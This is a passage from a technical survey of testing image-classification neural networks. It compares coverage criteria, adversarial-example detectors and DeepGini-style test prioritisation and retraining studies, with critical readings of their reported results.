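This is the strongest evidence against the original experiments, but the method can miss some real effects. Spearman correlation detects only a steady rise or fall. If coverage were highest for an even mixture of altered and unaltered images, the correlation could be near zero even though the attack affected coverage. Chen and colleagues also count every error separately, even when many images expose the same weakness. A criterion might help a tester find more kinds of error without finding more errors overall, and they acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish the two.

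For sets made only of unaltered images, no criterion had even a moderate correlation with the share of errors. This result is weaker evidence because accurate models make few errors on such sets. LeNet-5 was 98.68% accurate, so it misclassified about 13 images in a typical set of 1,000.

### How much the settings matter

Likelihood-based surprise coverage performed best in Chen and colleagues' study, with at least moderate correlations for five of the nine models. But the correlations depend heavily on U, the upper limit on surprise scores. Chen and colleagues first set U to the highest score of any test image, then tried a lower limit that excluded about the top tenth of scores. For FGSM, the correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on MNIST and from 0.71 to −0.86 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial images tend to have high scores, so a lower limit probably excludes many of them. Kim and colleagues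 introduced the limit to exclude irrelevant images, but Chen and colleagues found no guidance on where to set it.

The other criteria are also sensitive to their settings. When Ma and colleagues widened each neuron's normal range by one standard deviation of its outputs in both directions, boundary coverage for LeNet-4 on S0 fell from 9.1% to 0.3%, or one of 296 corner cases. Adding JSMA images tripled coverage to 1.0%, or three corner cases, but an increase of two corner cases is weak evidence.

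The main choice in measuring transfer knowledge coverage is how many neurons to include. With 20% of the candidate neurons, adding FGSM images raised the score for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 38.76% to 45.14%. With 30%, the score only rose from 25.57% to 25.58%. The choice of second dataset also affects the score. Replacing pictures of clothing with handwritten letters and digits raised the score for LeNet-1 on the same MNIST test set from 30.23% to 71.43%.

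Importance-driven coverage varies by layer. For LeNet-4 with four important neurons, Gerasimou and colleagues measured 33.9% in the first layer they tested and 86.0% in the last. They recommend measuring it in the network's second-to-last layer, which responds to the most meaningful features.

Two coverage scores are therefore comparable only if the tester used the same settings for both, including the training images used to set each neuron's range. Computing time may limit the choice of criterion. For a set of 1,000 images, Chen and colleagues needed an average of 4.2 minutes for neuron coverage, 8.4 for k-multisection coverage and 14.9 for distance-based surprise coverage. The averages include large ImageNet models, but for LeNet-5 on MNIST, every criterion took half a minute or less.

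### Coverage and robustness

Yizhen Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether models with higher coverage are also more robust. (A different Dong introduced the momentum attack.) They trained 25 models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked each with FGSM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. They then retrained each model three times, adding the images from one attack each time, for a total of 100 models. Generating the adversarial images took 1,810 GPU hours.

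For each model, they computed 25 measures: eight of coverage, two of robustness, and 15 of the strength of the attacks and the effects of retraining. One robustness measure, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much the output can change relative to a change in the image. For a simple layer, it is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron. The four-pixel model has weights of 2, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, so its constant is 4, and changing each pixel by ε can move its score by at most 4ε. The other measure, the CLEVER score, estimates a distance from a given image within which no adversarial example exists.

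Dong and colleagues compared the measures with Kendall's rank correlation, which checks, for every pair of models, whether the one with higher coverage is also more robust. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs, and if 60% agree and 40% disagree, the correlation is 0.2. The researchers found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and concluded that improving coverage does not help improve robustness.

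This undermines the use of high coverage as a sign that a model is safe. It is less relevant to whether coverage can identify the better of two test sets for a single model. The robustness measures are also indirect, since neither is the same as accuracy under a strong attack. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of many layers can greatly overstate a deep network's sensitivity.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) reports a preliminary study on two datasets. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the search for adversarial examples may do more to expose errors than coverage does. If so, a tool that combines an attack with a coverage goal could find many errors mainly because of the attack.

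Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested that combination in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term rewarding higher neuron coverage to existing attacks and evaluated 2,095 test suites. Suites with higher neuron coverage tended to expose fewer errors, contain less natural images and produce a narrower mix of predicted classes. The study tested coverage as a goal for generating images more directly than the earlier experiments, which measured coverage only after generating the images. But it examined only neuron coverage, the criterion that had responded least to adversarial images in DeepGauge.

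### The defence of coverage

Ma and colleagues had already written that higher coverage does not necessarily reveal new defects, in neural networks or in ordinary software. Chen and colleagues cite a similar finding for Java programs, where coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the ability to find bugs once researchers controlled for the number of tests. Weak correlations alone therefore don't make neural coverage worse than the software coverage it imitates. Ordinary statement coverage does have one clear advantage, because a tester can look at an instruction that no test has run and work out what it does, but can't do the same with an empty section of a neuron's range.

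In the main published reply, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) accepted that earlier criteria had little connection with the quality of a test set, but attributed this to treating each neuron separately. Their alternative, neural coverage, measures how the outputs of a whole layer vary together across the test images. They reported that it was strongly related to the diversity of test sets and helped find errors.

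In their 2026 review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues dispute that defence. They find that neural coverage breaks two basic rules: a score should never fall when the tester adds images, and it should not depend on the order in which the images arrive. Scores based on variation can easily break the first rule. If a neuron gives outputs of 0 and 4 for two images, the variance is 4, but adding two images with outputs of 2 lowers it to 2. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also question how Yuan and colleagues decided which of their test sets were better before comparing coverage scores.

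## Flagging and ranking inputs that may fail

Coverage criteria score whole test sets, but other methods score each image. Testers use these scores to flag images that an attacker may have altered, or to rank unlabelled images so that people label the likely errors first. Researchers often evaluate both uses on adversarial sets, and the results depend heavily on whether the attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

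### Scores for detection

Feinman and colleagues built their detector on two scores, density and dropout uncertainty. Density measures how closely an image resembles the training images of the class that the model predicts. It compares images by the outputs of the last hidden layer, just before the class outputs, instead of by their pixels:

density = Σ exp(−dᵢ² / σ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance to the i-th training image of the predicted class, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. With σ = 1, training images at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 contribute about 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, so the density is 1.17. For an image whose distances are 2, 2.5 and 3, the density is only 0.02, which suggests the image doesn't belong to the predicted class.

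Density works less well when an attack has pushed an image close to the training images of the wrong class, so Feinman and colleagues added dropout uncertainty. Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. They left it on during testing, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the outputs varied. For example, if a class gets a probability of 0.9 in each of four runs, the variance is 0, while probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 give a variance of about 0.07. They then combined the density and uncertainty scores into one using logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

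Xingjun Ma and colleagues used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the data around an image seem to fill. On a flat surface, doubling the search distance brings in about four times as many neighbours, and in three dimensions about eight times as many. With many dimensions, most of the neighbours lie near the edge of the search region, at almost the same distance. The estimate uses the distances r₁ to rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

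LID = −1 / [(1/k) × Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]

Four neighbours at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an estimate of about 1.7, while distances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give about 10.5. Ma and colleagues expected higher values for adversarial images. Natural images vary in relatively few ways, but an attack can change every pixel independently, which moves the image away from the region that natural images occupy. They computed the estimate at every layer, using neighbours from a random group of 100 normal images, and used the results as inputs to a logistic regression classifier.

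The likelihood-based surprise score from Kim and colleagues is the negative logarithm of a density much like Feinman and colleagues'. Their distance-based score is

surprise = a / b

where a is the distance from the image to the nearest training image with the same predicted label, and b is the distance from that training image to the nearest one with a different label. If a is 3 and b is 6, the score is 0.5. If a is 9 and b is still 6, the score rises to 1.5, because the image is now further from its own class than that class is from its nearest rival.

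### Detection results

The usual measure of a detector is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. If three adversarial images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the adversarial image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 89%. Users of the detector still have to choose a cutoff, and a lower cutoff catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

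| Dataset | Score | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Density and dropout | 90.57% | 97.23% | 82.06% | 98.13% | 97.94% |
| MNIST | LID | 96.89% | 99.60% | 99.83% | 92.24% | 99.24% |
| MNIST | Distance-based surprise | 98.34% | 99.38% | 96.97% | 97.10% | 99.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Density and dropout | 72.23% | 81.05% | 95.41% | 91.52% | 92.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 82.38% | 82.51% | 99.78% | 95.87% | 98.94% |
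| CIFAR-10 | Distance-based surprise | 76.81% | 72.93% | 71.66% | 88.96% | 92.84% |
| SVHN | Density and dropout | 89.04% | 82.12% | 99.91% | 91.34% | 92.82% |
| SVHN | LID | 97.61% | 87.55% | 99.72% | 95.07% | 97.60% |

With all the attacks pooled, Feinman and colleagues' detector reached 92.59% on MNIST, 85.54% on CIFAR-10 and 90.20% on SVHN.

The table is a poor guide to which score is best because the three studies set different tasks. Feinman and colleagues trained one detector on all the attacks, while the other two groups trained a separate detector for each attack. Kim and colleagues compared adversarial images only with the original test images. The other two groups also counted noisy images as ordinary, which makes the task harder because the detector can't just flag any image that looks disturbed. Ma and colleagues made a fair comparison by computing density and dropout uncertainty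 on their own networks and images. LID did better in all 15 combinations of dataset and attack.

The surprise scores depend heavily on which layer of the network the tester uses. On MNIST, likelihood-based surprise detected Carlini-Wagner images with a ROC-AUC of 99.61% in one layer but only 37.96% in the last hidden layer, where those images were less surprising than the originals. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the same score separated BIM-B images from the originals almost perfectly (99.77%) but did little better than chance on BIM-A images (51.86%). A tester without examples of an attack cannot know which layer to use to detect it.

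Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, found on MNIST that surprise scores can also be highly sensitive to random variation in training, such as the starting weights, so retraining the same network can change the result. They also cut the computing time by up to 97%. Computing time is a practical obstacle for the distance-based score, which compares every test image with the whole training set.

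A detector trained on one attack often works on others, but not always. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 and tested them on the other four attacks. The LID detector's ROC-AUC ranged from 82.30% to 93.32%. The dropout detector did nearly as well on three of the attacks but scored 2.65% on BIM-B, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to flag high uncertainty and BIM-B images had less uncertainty than ordinary ones. A detector that used the same uncertainty score but was trained on BIM-B images reached 97.32%, because it could learn to flag low uncertainty instead. Attacks designed to evade a detector are a harder test. Ma and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner made density-based detection substantially harder by building the density score into the attack's objective.

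### Ranking with DeepGini

Kim and colleagues also found that their networks mislabelled surprising images more often, even among unaltered test images. A score of this kind can therefore save labelling work by helping a company choose which images to label. The company may collect millions of images from a system in use, far more than people can label, and it learns most from those the model gets wrong.

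DeepGini, from Feng and colleagues, ranks images using only the model's output probabilities:

DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

If someone drew two classes at random according to these probabilities, the formula gives the chance that they would differ. The score is 0 when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and it is highest when all N classes are equally likely. With ten classes, the maximum is 0.9. Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with four images and three classes:

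| Image | Probabilities | DeepGini | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.62 | 2 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.34 | 4 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 3 |
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | 1 |

To judge an order, they use the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), a standard measure in software testing. With n images, of which the model mislabels k, and with o₁ to oₖ as the places of those errors in the order,

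APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + oₖ) / (k × n) + 1 / (2n)

Suppose people label the four images and find that the model was wrong about C, which is ranked third, and D, which is ranked first. The APFD is then 1 − 4/8 + 1/8 = 0.625. The best order puts both errors first and scores 0.75, while the worst puts them last and scores 0.25. A random order averages 0.5.

The best possible score is 1 − k/(2n), so it falls as errors become more common. If the model mislabels 80% of the images, as it may on a set of mostly adversarial examples, a perfect order scores only 0.6. Feng and colleagues therefore rescale the measure so that the best order scores 1 and the worst scores 0, which turns the 0.625 into 0.75.

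### DeepGini against coverage

Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with two ways of ranking images by coverage. The "total" method starts with the image that has the highest coverage on its own. The "additional" method repeatedly picks the image that adds the most to what the earlier ones covered. The table gives rescaled scores for LeNet-5 on MNIST, with the additional method for all the coverage criteria:

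| Ranking by | Original images | Originals and adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.658 | 0.490 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 0.639 | 0.340 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.638 | 0.339 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 0.599 | Unfinished after 12 hours |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.384 | 0.307 |
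| Top-1 coverage | 0.023 | 0.001 |

Coverage gives little basis for ranking most images. Every image activates the same number of top-k neurons, so the total method gives them all the same score. The additional method soon reaches maximum coverage. Just 86 of the 10,000 original images gave the same top-1 coverage as the whole set, and 38 gave the same boundary coverage. The remaining thousands of images are tied or nearly tied. DeepGini ranked the original images in 0.45 seconds, while distance-based surprise coverage took about 20 minutes and k-multisection coverage took more than nine hours.

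The scores for top-1 coverage are suspiciously low. Feng and colleagues say they order tied images at random, which should give about 0.5, but a score of 0.001 means almost every error came last. A list with all the originals before all the adversarial images would score about 0.001, so the program may have left tied images in the order it loaded them.

The 0.991 for DeepGini is also hard to interpret, because Feng and colleagues' networks mislabelled every adversarial image before retraining, and these images made up about 80% of the combined set. Suppose LeNet-5 also mislabelled 100 of the 10,000 original images. A method that ranked all the adversarial images first and then the originals in random order would score about 0.999, even though it would be no better than chance at finding the errors among the originals. DeepGini's 0.984 on the original images is better evidence that it can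 find those errors.

### Errors just past the boundary

Weiss and Tonella (2022) object in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* that adversarial sets give DeepGini an unfair advantage. They argue that most attacks make the smallest change that will cause an error, so the model assigns the wrong class only a slightly higher probability than the right one. DeepGini measures this kind of uncertainty, whereas coverage and surprise scores measure activity inside the network.

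If a three-class model gives an unaltered image probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the image's DeepGini score is about 0.04. An attack that stops at the first error might leave the probabilities at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01, which raises the score to 0.51. If the attack continues until they are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the score falls back to 0.04 because the model is now as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one. DeepGini then ranks the altered image the same as the original.

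Feinman and colleagues' experiment offers a test of the objection, because BIM-A stops at the first error and BIM-B continues well past it. They measured how often an attacked image had higher dropout uncertainty than its seed:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM-B | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

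JSMA stops once it reaches its target class, and Carlini-Wagner normally stops at the decision boundary, so the high figures for both fit the objection. The 4.0% for BIM-B shows that the bias can also go in the opposite direction. An uncertainty score would rank most of those images below their unaltered seeds, although the model misclassifies nearly all the attacked images. Dropout uncertainty isn't the same as DeepGini, but both are usually high when a model's prediction is split between classes.

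Feng and colleagues' adversarial set contained JSMA and Carlini-Wagner images, so the objection applies to at least a large part of it. They also used BIM but did not say which version. If it was the version that keeps altering an image after it crosses the decision boundary, those images would have made DeepGini's task harder.

### Replication with corrupted images

Weiss and Tonella also objected that adversarial changes are unlike anything a system would encounter by accident. They repeated the study with corrupted images, which imitate ordinary faults such as noise, blur and changes in brightness. They took the corrupted MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from existing collections, MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C. They replaced SVHN with IMDB, a set of film reviews, and kept Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

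They wrote their own code without consulting the original and trained 100 models for each dataset, because chance differences in training can change a ranking. They compared 39 methods: DeepGini, 24 based on neuron coverage, ten based on surprise and four other measures of uncertainty. Two of those four are even simpler than DeepGini. One subtracts the highest probability from 1, and the other subtracts the gap between the two highest probabilities from 1. In the four-image example, both give the same order as DeepGini: D, A, C, B.

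The table gives average APFD scores for the original test set and for a set of twice the size that also contained corrupted images.

| Ranking by | MNIST, originals | MNIST, with corrupted images | CIFAR-10, originals | CIFAR-10, with corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.22% | 87.80% | 70.89% | 68.90% |
| 1 − highest probability | 98.22% | 88.09% | 70.81% | 68.79% |
| 1 − gap between the top two | 98.21% | 88.61% | 70.55% | 68.47% |
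| Dropout, 200 runs | 97.35% | 90.59% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.48% | 69.73% | 61.17% | 57.93% |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 87.47% | 65.13% | 49.77% | 47.28% |
| Strong-activation coverage | 51.30% | 70.36% | 50.31% | 49.88% |
| Top-1 coverage | 49.75% | 56.02% | 50.13% | 50.61% |

The replication confirmed Feng and colleagues' main finding. DeepGini ranked errors better than every coverage and surprise method on all four datasets, with or without corrupted inputs, and was much faster. Most coverage methods were no better than a random order. Top-1 coverage scored about 50% on the original MNIST inputs, which supports the suspicion that the 0.023 in the original study came from how the program handled ties.

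The main change from the original results was that Weiss and Tonella found no statistically significant difference between DeepGini and the simpler measures of uncertainty. With only two classes, as in the film reviews, these measures always rank inputs in the same order, so their scores on that dataset were identical. Feng and colleagues had chosen DeepGini over entropy, another standard measure of uncertainty, because they considered it easier to compute and explain, but they had not tested the two against each other. In the replication, entropy did about as well as DeepGini.

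DeepGini's MNIST score was also more than ten points lower with corrupted images than Feng and colleagues had reported with adversarial ones. Part of that drop may come from a difference in scale, because Weiss and Tonella do not mention rescaling their scores. Their MNIST models labelled 99.15% of the originals and 93.68% of the mixed set correctly. If their scores are raw, rescaling them with these accuracies would give DeepGini about 0.986 for the originals and 0.90 for the mixed set. The first figure almost matches Feng and colleagues' 0.984, but the second is still well below their 0.991.

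However, the corrupted images hurt the surprise scores even more. On MNIST, DeepGini's lead over distance-based surprise grew from 5.7 points on the originals to 18.1 on the mixed set. Adversarial images may have inflated DeepGini's score, as Weiss and Tonella argued, but its lead over competing methods did not depend on them.

Corrupted sets avoid the stopping-rule problem because nobody designs them around a particular model's outputs. Every tester can use the same files, which remain valid when a model changes. But nobody searches for a model's weak points when making these sets, so they provide little evidence about the worst case. In the replication, the models still labelled about 88% of the corrupted MNIST images correctly, judging by the accuracy on the mixed set.

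### Ranking methods from 2026

Two newer methods try to find errors that a model makes with confidence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, introduced DuFP, which combines two scores much as Feinman and colleagues' detector did. "Ambiguity" compares how well an image fits the predicted class with how well it fits the strongest rival. "Atypicality" is high when the predicted class has few training images nearby, even if no other class is a better fit. Both use distances in the network's second-to-last layer. After putting them on a scale from 0 to 1, the program usually computes

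score = 0.8 × ambiguity + 0.2 × atypicality

An image with an ambiguity of 0.3 and an atypicality of 0.9 scores 0.42. It ranks above one with an ambiguity of 0.4 and an atypicality of 0.1, which scores 0.34, even though the first image is less ambiguous.

Li and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN but not MNIST. They applied one of five attacks, chosen at random, to each test image: FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool. They then built the adversarial set from half of the attacked images and half of the originals, which gives 5,000 of each for CIFAR-10 and 13,016 of each for SVHN, a set-size ratio of 1. The scores below are APFD as a percentage, without rescaling.

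| Dataset | Ranking by | Originals | Corrupted images | Half adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DeepGini | 77.2 | 70.1 | 49.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DuFP | 78.8 | 72.5 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neuron coverage, total method | 46.2 | 48.2 | 54.9 |
| SVHN | DeepGini | 88.7 | 87.8 | 50.3 |
| SVHN | DuFP | 90.9 | 90.0 | 65.8 |
| SVHN | Neuron coverage, total method | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |

On the adversarial sets, DeepGini did no better than a random order, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found. On SVHN, plain neuron coverage beat every other method. The most likely reason is the choice of attacks. BIM and PGD often run for a fixed number of steps, which can leave the model confident in its wrong answer. DeepGini then ranks those images below originals that the model labels correctly but with lower confidence. The paper gives neither the value of ε nor separate results for each attack,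 so readers cannot check this explanation.

DuFP had the best score in 14 of 18 tests and came second in the other four. It beat DeepGini by only about two points on unaltered and corrupted images in both datasets. Its margin was larger on the adversarial sets, but its score of 55.6 on the adversarial CIFAR-10 set is only modestly better than chance. If every attacked image caused an error, about 60% of that set would be errors, and a perfect ranking would score about 70.

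Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, look for images on which a model's predictions kept changing during training. Their method, NCIP, compares the finished model's probabilities with those of 30 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. For each checkpoint, it adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. If a checkpoint gave probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and the finished model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 0.3. NCIP averages these results over the checkpoints, then combines the average with the gap between the finished model's top two probabilities.

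For the adversarial tests, Liu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 and two harder image datasets with FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. For each model, they combined the adversarial images from all four attacks into one test set and left out the original images. Attacking every CIFAR-10 test image would give 40,000 images. FGSM, BIM and PGD had an L∞ limit of 8/255, and BIM and PGD took ten steps of 2/255. They used MNIST only with unaltered images, and on LeNet-5 NCIP scored 0.986 and DeepGini scored 0.985.

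Their measure counts the errors found up to each place in the order, adds up these counts and divides by the total for a perfect order. A perfect order scores 1, but a random one can score well above 0.5 when errors are common. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Ranking by | Originals, whole set | Adversarial, first 500 | Adversarial, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.528 | 0.686 | 0.748 |
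| DeepGini | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.836 |
| TDPR | 0.922 | 0.936 | 0.937 |
| NCIP | 0.952 | 0.944 | 0.926 |

An earlier method, TDPR, also uses the model's behaviour during training and had the best average over all the adversarial sets. Both methods need checkpoints, so a tester who has only the finished model cannot use them.

Judging by the random order's score for the first 500 images, the model mislabelled about two-thirds of the adversarial set. DeepGini did almost as well as NCIP over the first 500 places, but over the whole set it closed only about a third of the gap between a random order and a perfect one, compared with about 70% for NCIP. A mix of two kinds of error in the set could explain this. DeepGini would rank Carlini-Wagner images just past the decision boundary at the top and confident errors from BIM and PGD at the bottom.

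Neither paper fully answers Weiss and Tonella's objection. Li and colleagues added corrupted images and reported them separately, which shows that their method's small advantage does not depend on attacks. Liu and colleagues used no corrupted images, but they left the originals out of the adversarial set, so a method cannot score well just by telling attacked images from clean ones. Both papers pool attacks that stop near the boundary with attacks that usually go past it, so a method's score depends partly on the mix. Ranking BIM-A and BIM-B images in separate sets, made from the same seeds at the same ε, would show how much the stopping rule affects the score.

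## Retraining on part of an adversarial set

Developers can also use an adversarial set to try to improve the model. They train it further on some of the altered images, each with its seed's label, and check whether it makes fewer errors on the rest. Researchers use the same experiment to compare ranking methods, since training on the images that a good method ranks first should improve the model the most.

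The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Attack the model to produce an adversarial set.
2. Split the set into a retraining pool and an evaluation set.
3. Select some images from the pool and retrain the model, usually on these images together with the original training data.
4. Measure the retrained model's accuracy on the evaluation set.

### How adversarial training differs

Adversarial training, the method behind Mądry and colleagues' models, attacks the model again at every training step. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *RobOT*, a testing framework that includes retraining, write its aim as

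minimize over θ: (1/n) × Σ max J(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ)

where the maximum is over every x′ᵢ within ε of the training image xᵢ. The program takes a small batch of images, attacks them using the current weights θ, and changes the weights to reduce the loss J on the altered images. It then attacks the next batch using the new weights. With seven PGD steps per image, one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 350,000 gradient steps for the attacks alone.

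Retraining on a stored set needs only one round of attacks, but the images stay fixed while the model changes. In the earlier example of two four-pixel models, if retraining turned the first model into the second, accuracy on the stored image would rise from 0% to 100%, but a new attack would fool the model as easily as before.

### A hundred images chosen by surprise

Kim and colleagues tested whether surprise scores can guide retraining. They defined four overlapping ranges on the scale of scores, which ends at a limit U: the lowest quarter, the lowest half, the lowest three quarters and the whole scale. From each range they drew 100 adversarial images at random and trained the model on them for five epochs, or passes through the data. They repeated this 20 times and measured accuracy on the entire adversarial set. The table gives the average accuracy for distance-based surprise.

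| Dataset and attack | Before retraining | Lowest quarter | Lower half | Lower three quarters | Whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 11.65% | 15.60% | 19.67% | 26.37% | 27.69% |
| MNIST, BIM-A | 9.38% | 93.67% | 95.78% | 95.37% | 95.31% |
| MNIST, BIM-B | 9.38% | 9.90% | 9.40% | 40.81% | 40.94% |
| MNIST, JSMA | 18.88% | 74.56% | 76.16% | 78.01% | 76.60% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 8.92% | 12.80% | 12.46% | 12.37% | 13.61% |
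| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 6.13% | 14.86% | 14.64% | 13.81% | 13.12% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-A | 0.00% | 25.94% | 29.59% | 31.93% | 32.17% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-B | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.60% |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 2.68% | 34.92% | 34.49% | 35.61% | 37.32% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.31% | 44.21% | 44.79% | 46.16% | 46.21% |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 77.5%, is the relative increase in the first row from 15.60% accuracy with the narrowest range to 27.69% with the widest. (The paper's text misprints 27.69% as 28.69%.) The difference is 12 percentage points, and the better model still mislabels 72% of the FGSM images.

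Across both surprise scores and the two datasets, sampling from the whole scale gave the best result in 13 of 20 combinations, though often by very little. But drawing images at random from the whole scale is close to ordinary random selection, since it leaves out only images with scores above U. The experiment therefore suggests that choosing only unsurprising images is a mistake, but it doesn't show that choosing by surprise works better than choosing at random.

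Some of the results are hard to explain. For Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST, retraining on a sample from the whole scale gave 13.61% accuracy with distance-based surprise but 92.56% with likelihood-based surprise, although both samples should be nearly random draws from the same images. For BIM-B on CIFAR-10, a model retrained on any of the three narrower ranges classified only one of 10,000 images correctly, so it had not learned even the 100 images it trained on. Kim and colleagues don't report clean accuracy after retraining, so it may have fallen as adversarial accuracy rose.

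### The top tenth by DeepGini

Feng and colleagues split each network's adversarial set in half. They ranked the first half, added the top 1%, 2% and so on up to 10% to the training data, and trained a new network each time. They measured each new network's accuracy on the second half. The top 10% was about 1,985 images for LeNet-5 on MNIST and 400 for each of the two VGG-16 networks.

The old networks mislabelled every image in the second half, so accuracy started at 0%. These are the results after adding the top 10%, with the additional method for all the coverage criteria:

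| Ranking by | MNIST, LeNet-1 | MNIST, LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | SVHN, LeNet-5 | SVHN, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 93% | 93% | 97% |
| Neuron coverage | 83% | 85% | 92% | 76% | 80% | 74% |
| Boundary coverage | 84% | 88% | 92% | 78% | 81% | 75% |
| Strong-activation coverage | 82% | 87% | 91% | 76% | 81% | 76% |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 84% | 86% | 92% | 81% | 81% | 74% |
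| Distance-based surprise coverage | 84% | 87% | 92% | 82% | 82% | 75% |
| Top-1 coverage | 83% | 88% | 92% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

With the total method, the coverage rankings gave between 67% and 93%. DeepGini had the best result for every network, but LeNet-5's rise from 0% to 100% does not mean that it became immune to attack, because the evaluation images were made for the old weights. A network retrained without any adversarial images would probably also label some of those images correctly. Feng and colleagues don't report results for such a network, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the added images.

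The results table also has no row for random selection. The coverage rankings are a poor substitute because they leave thousands of images tied. Judging by the earlier ranking scores, the program may have left tied images in the order it loaded them. If so, the first 10% of a coverage ranking could have come mostly from one attack, while DeepGini chose from all four.

### Copies of the same seed

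An adversarial set made with four attacks contains up to four altered copies of each seed. If a tester splits the images at random, the FGSM copy of a handwritten 7 may go into the retraining pool and the BIM copy into the evaluation set. The retrained model can then label the BIM copy correctly because it has learned that particular 7.

Feng and colleagues say they divided the set evenly, but not whether they kept copies of the same seed together. With four copies of every seed and a random split, about 87.5% (1 − 0.5³) of the evaluation images would have at least one other copy in the pool. If the researchers chose 10% of the pool at random, about 14% (1 − 0.95³) of the evaluation images would have a copy in the training data. DeepGini might choose copies of the same seed together, which would change that figure. Overlap on this scale could inflate the accuracy, but it couldn't account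 for most of the rise.

The solution is to split the seeds before attacking them and keep all copies of a seed on the same side of the split. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026) does the equivalent with physics data, dividing the adversarial samples as it divides the originals. Splitting by seed also protects the measurement of clean accuracy, because retraining on altered copies of test images in S0 may make accuracy on those images too high.

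### Comparing with random selection

Weiss and Tonella replicated the DeepGini study with corrupted images instead of adversarial ones, and included random selection. They split each test set in two, chose images from one part for retraining, and measured accuracy on the other.

| Retraining images chosen by | MNIST, originals | MNIST, with corrupted images | CIFAR-10, originals | CIFAR-10, with corrupted images |
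|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 99.15% | 93.68% | 69.16% | 64.74% |
| Random selection | 99.15% | 95.52% | 69.42% | 65.66% |
| DeepGini | 99.22% | 96.41% | 69.52% | 66.23% |
| Distance-based surprise | 99.19% | 96.32% | 69.47% | 66.04% |
| Strong-activation coverage, total method | 99.17% | 95.66% | 69.51% | 65.81% |
| Boundary coverage, total method | 99.16% | 94.47% | 69.19% | 65.51% |

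On the mixed MNIST set, retraining on images chosen by DeepGini raised accuracy by 2.73 points, while retraining on randomly chosen images raised it by 1.84. On the mixed CIFAR-10 set, the gains were 1.49 and 0.92 points. Random selection therefore achieved more than 60% of DeepGini's gain on both sets. Boundary coverage also improved accuracy over the model without retraining, but by less than random selection did on both sets.

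DeepGini still did better than most of the coverage and surprise methods, as Feng and colleagues had found, but the differences were small. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference among DeepGini, the simpler uncertainty measures, and distance-based surprise for choosing retraining inputs.

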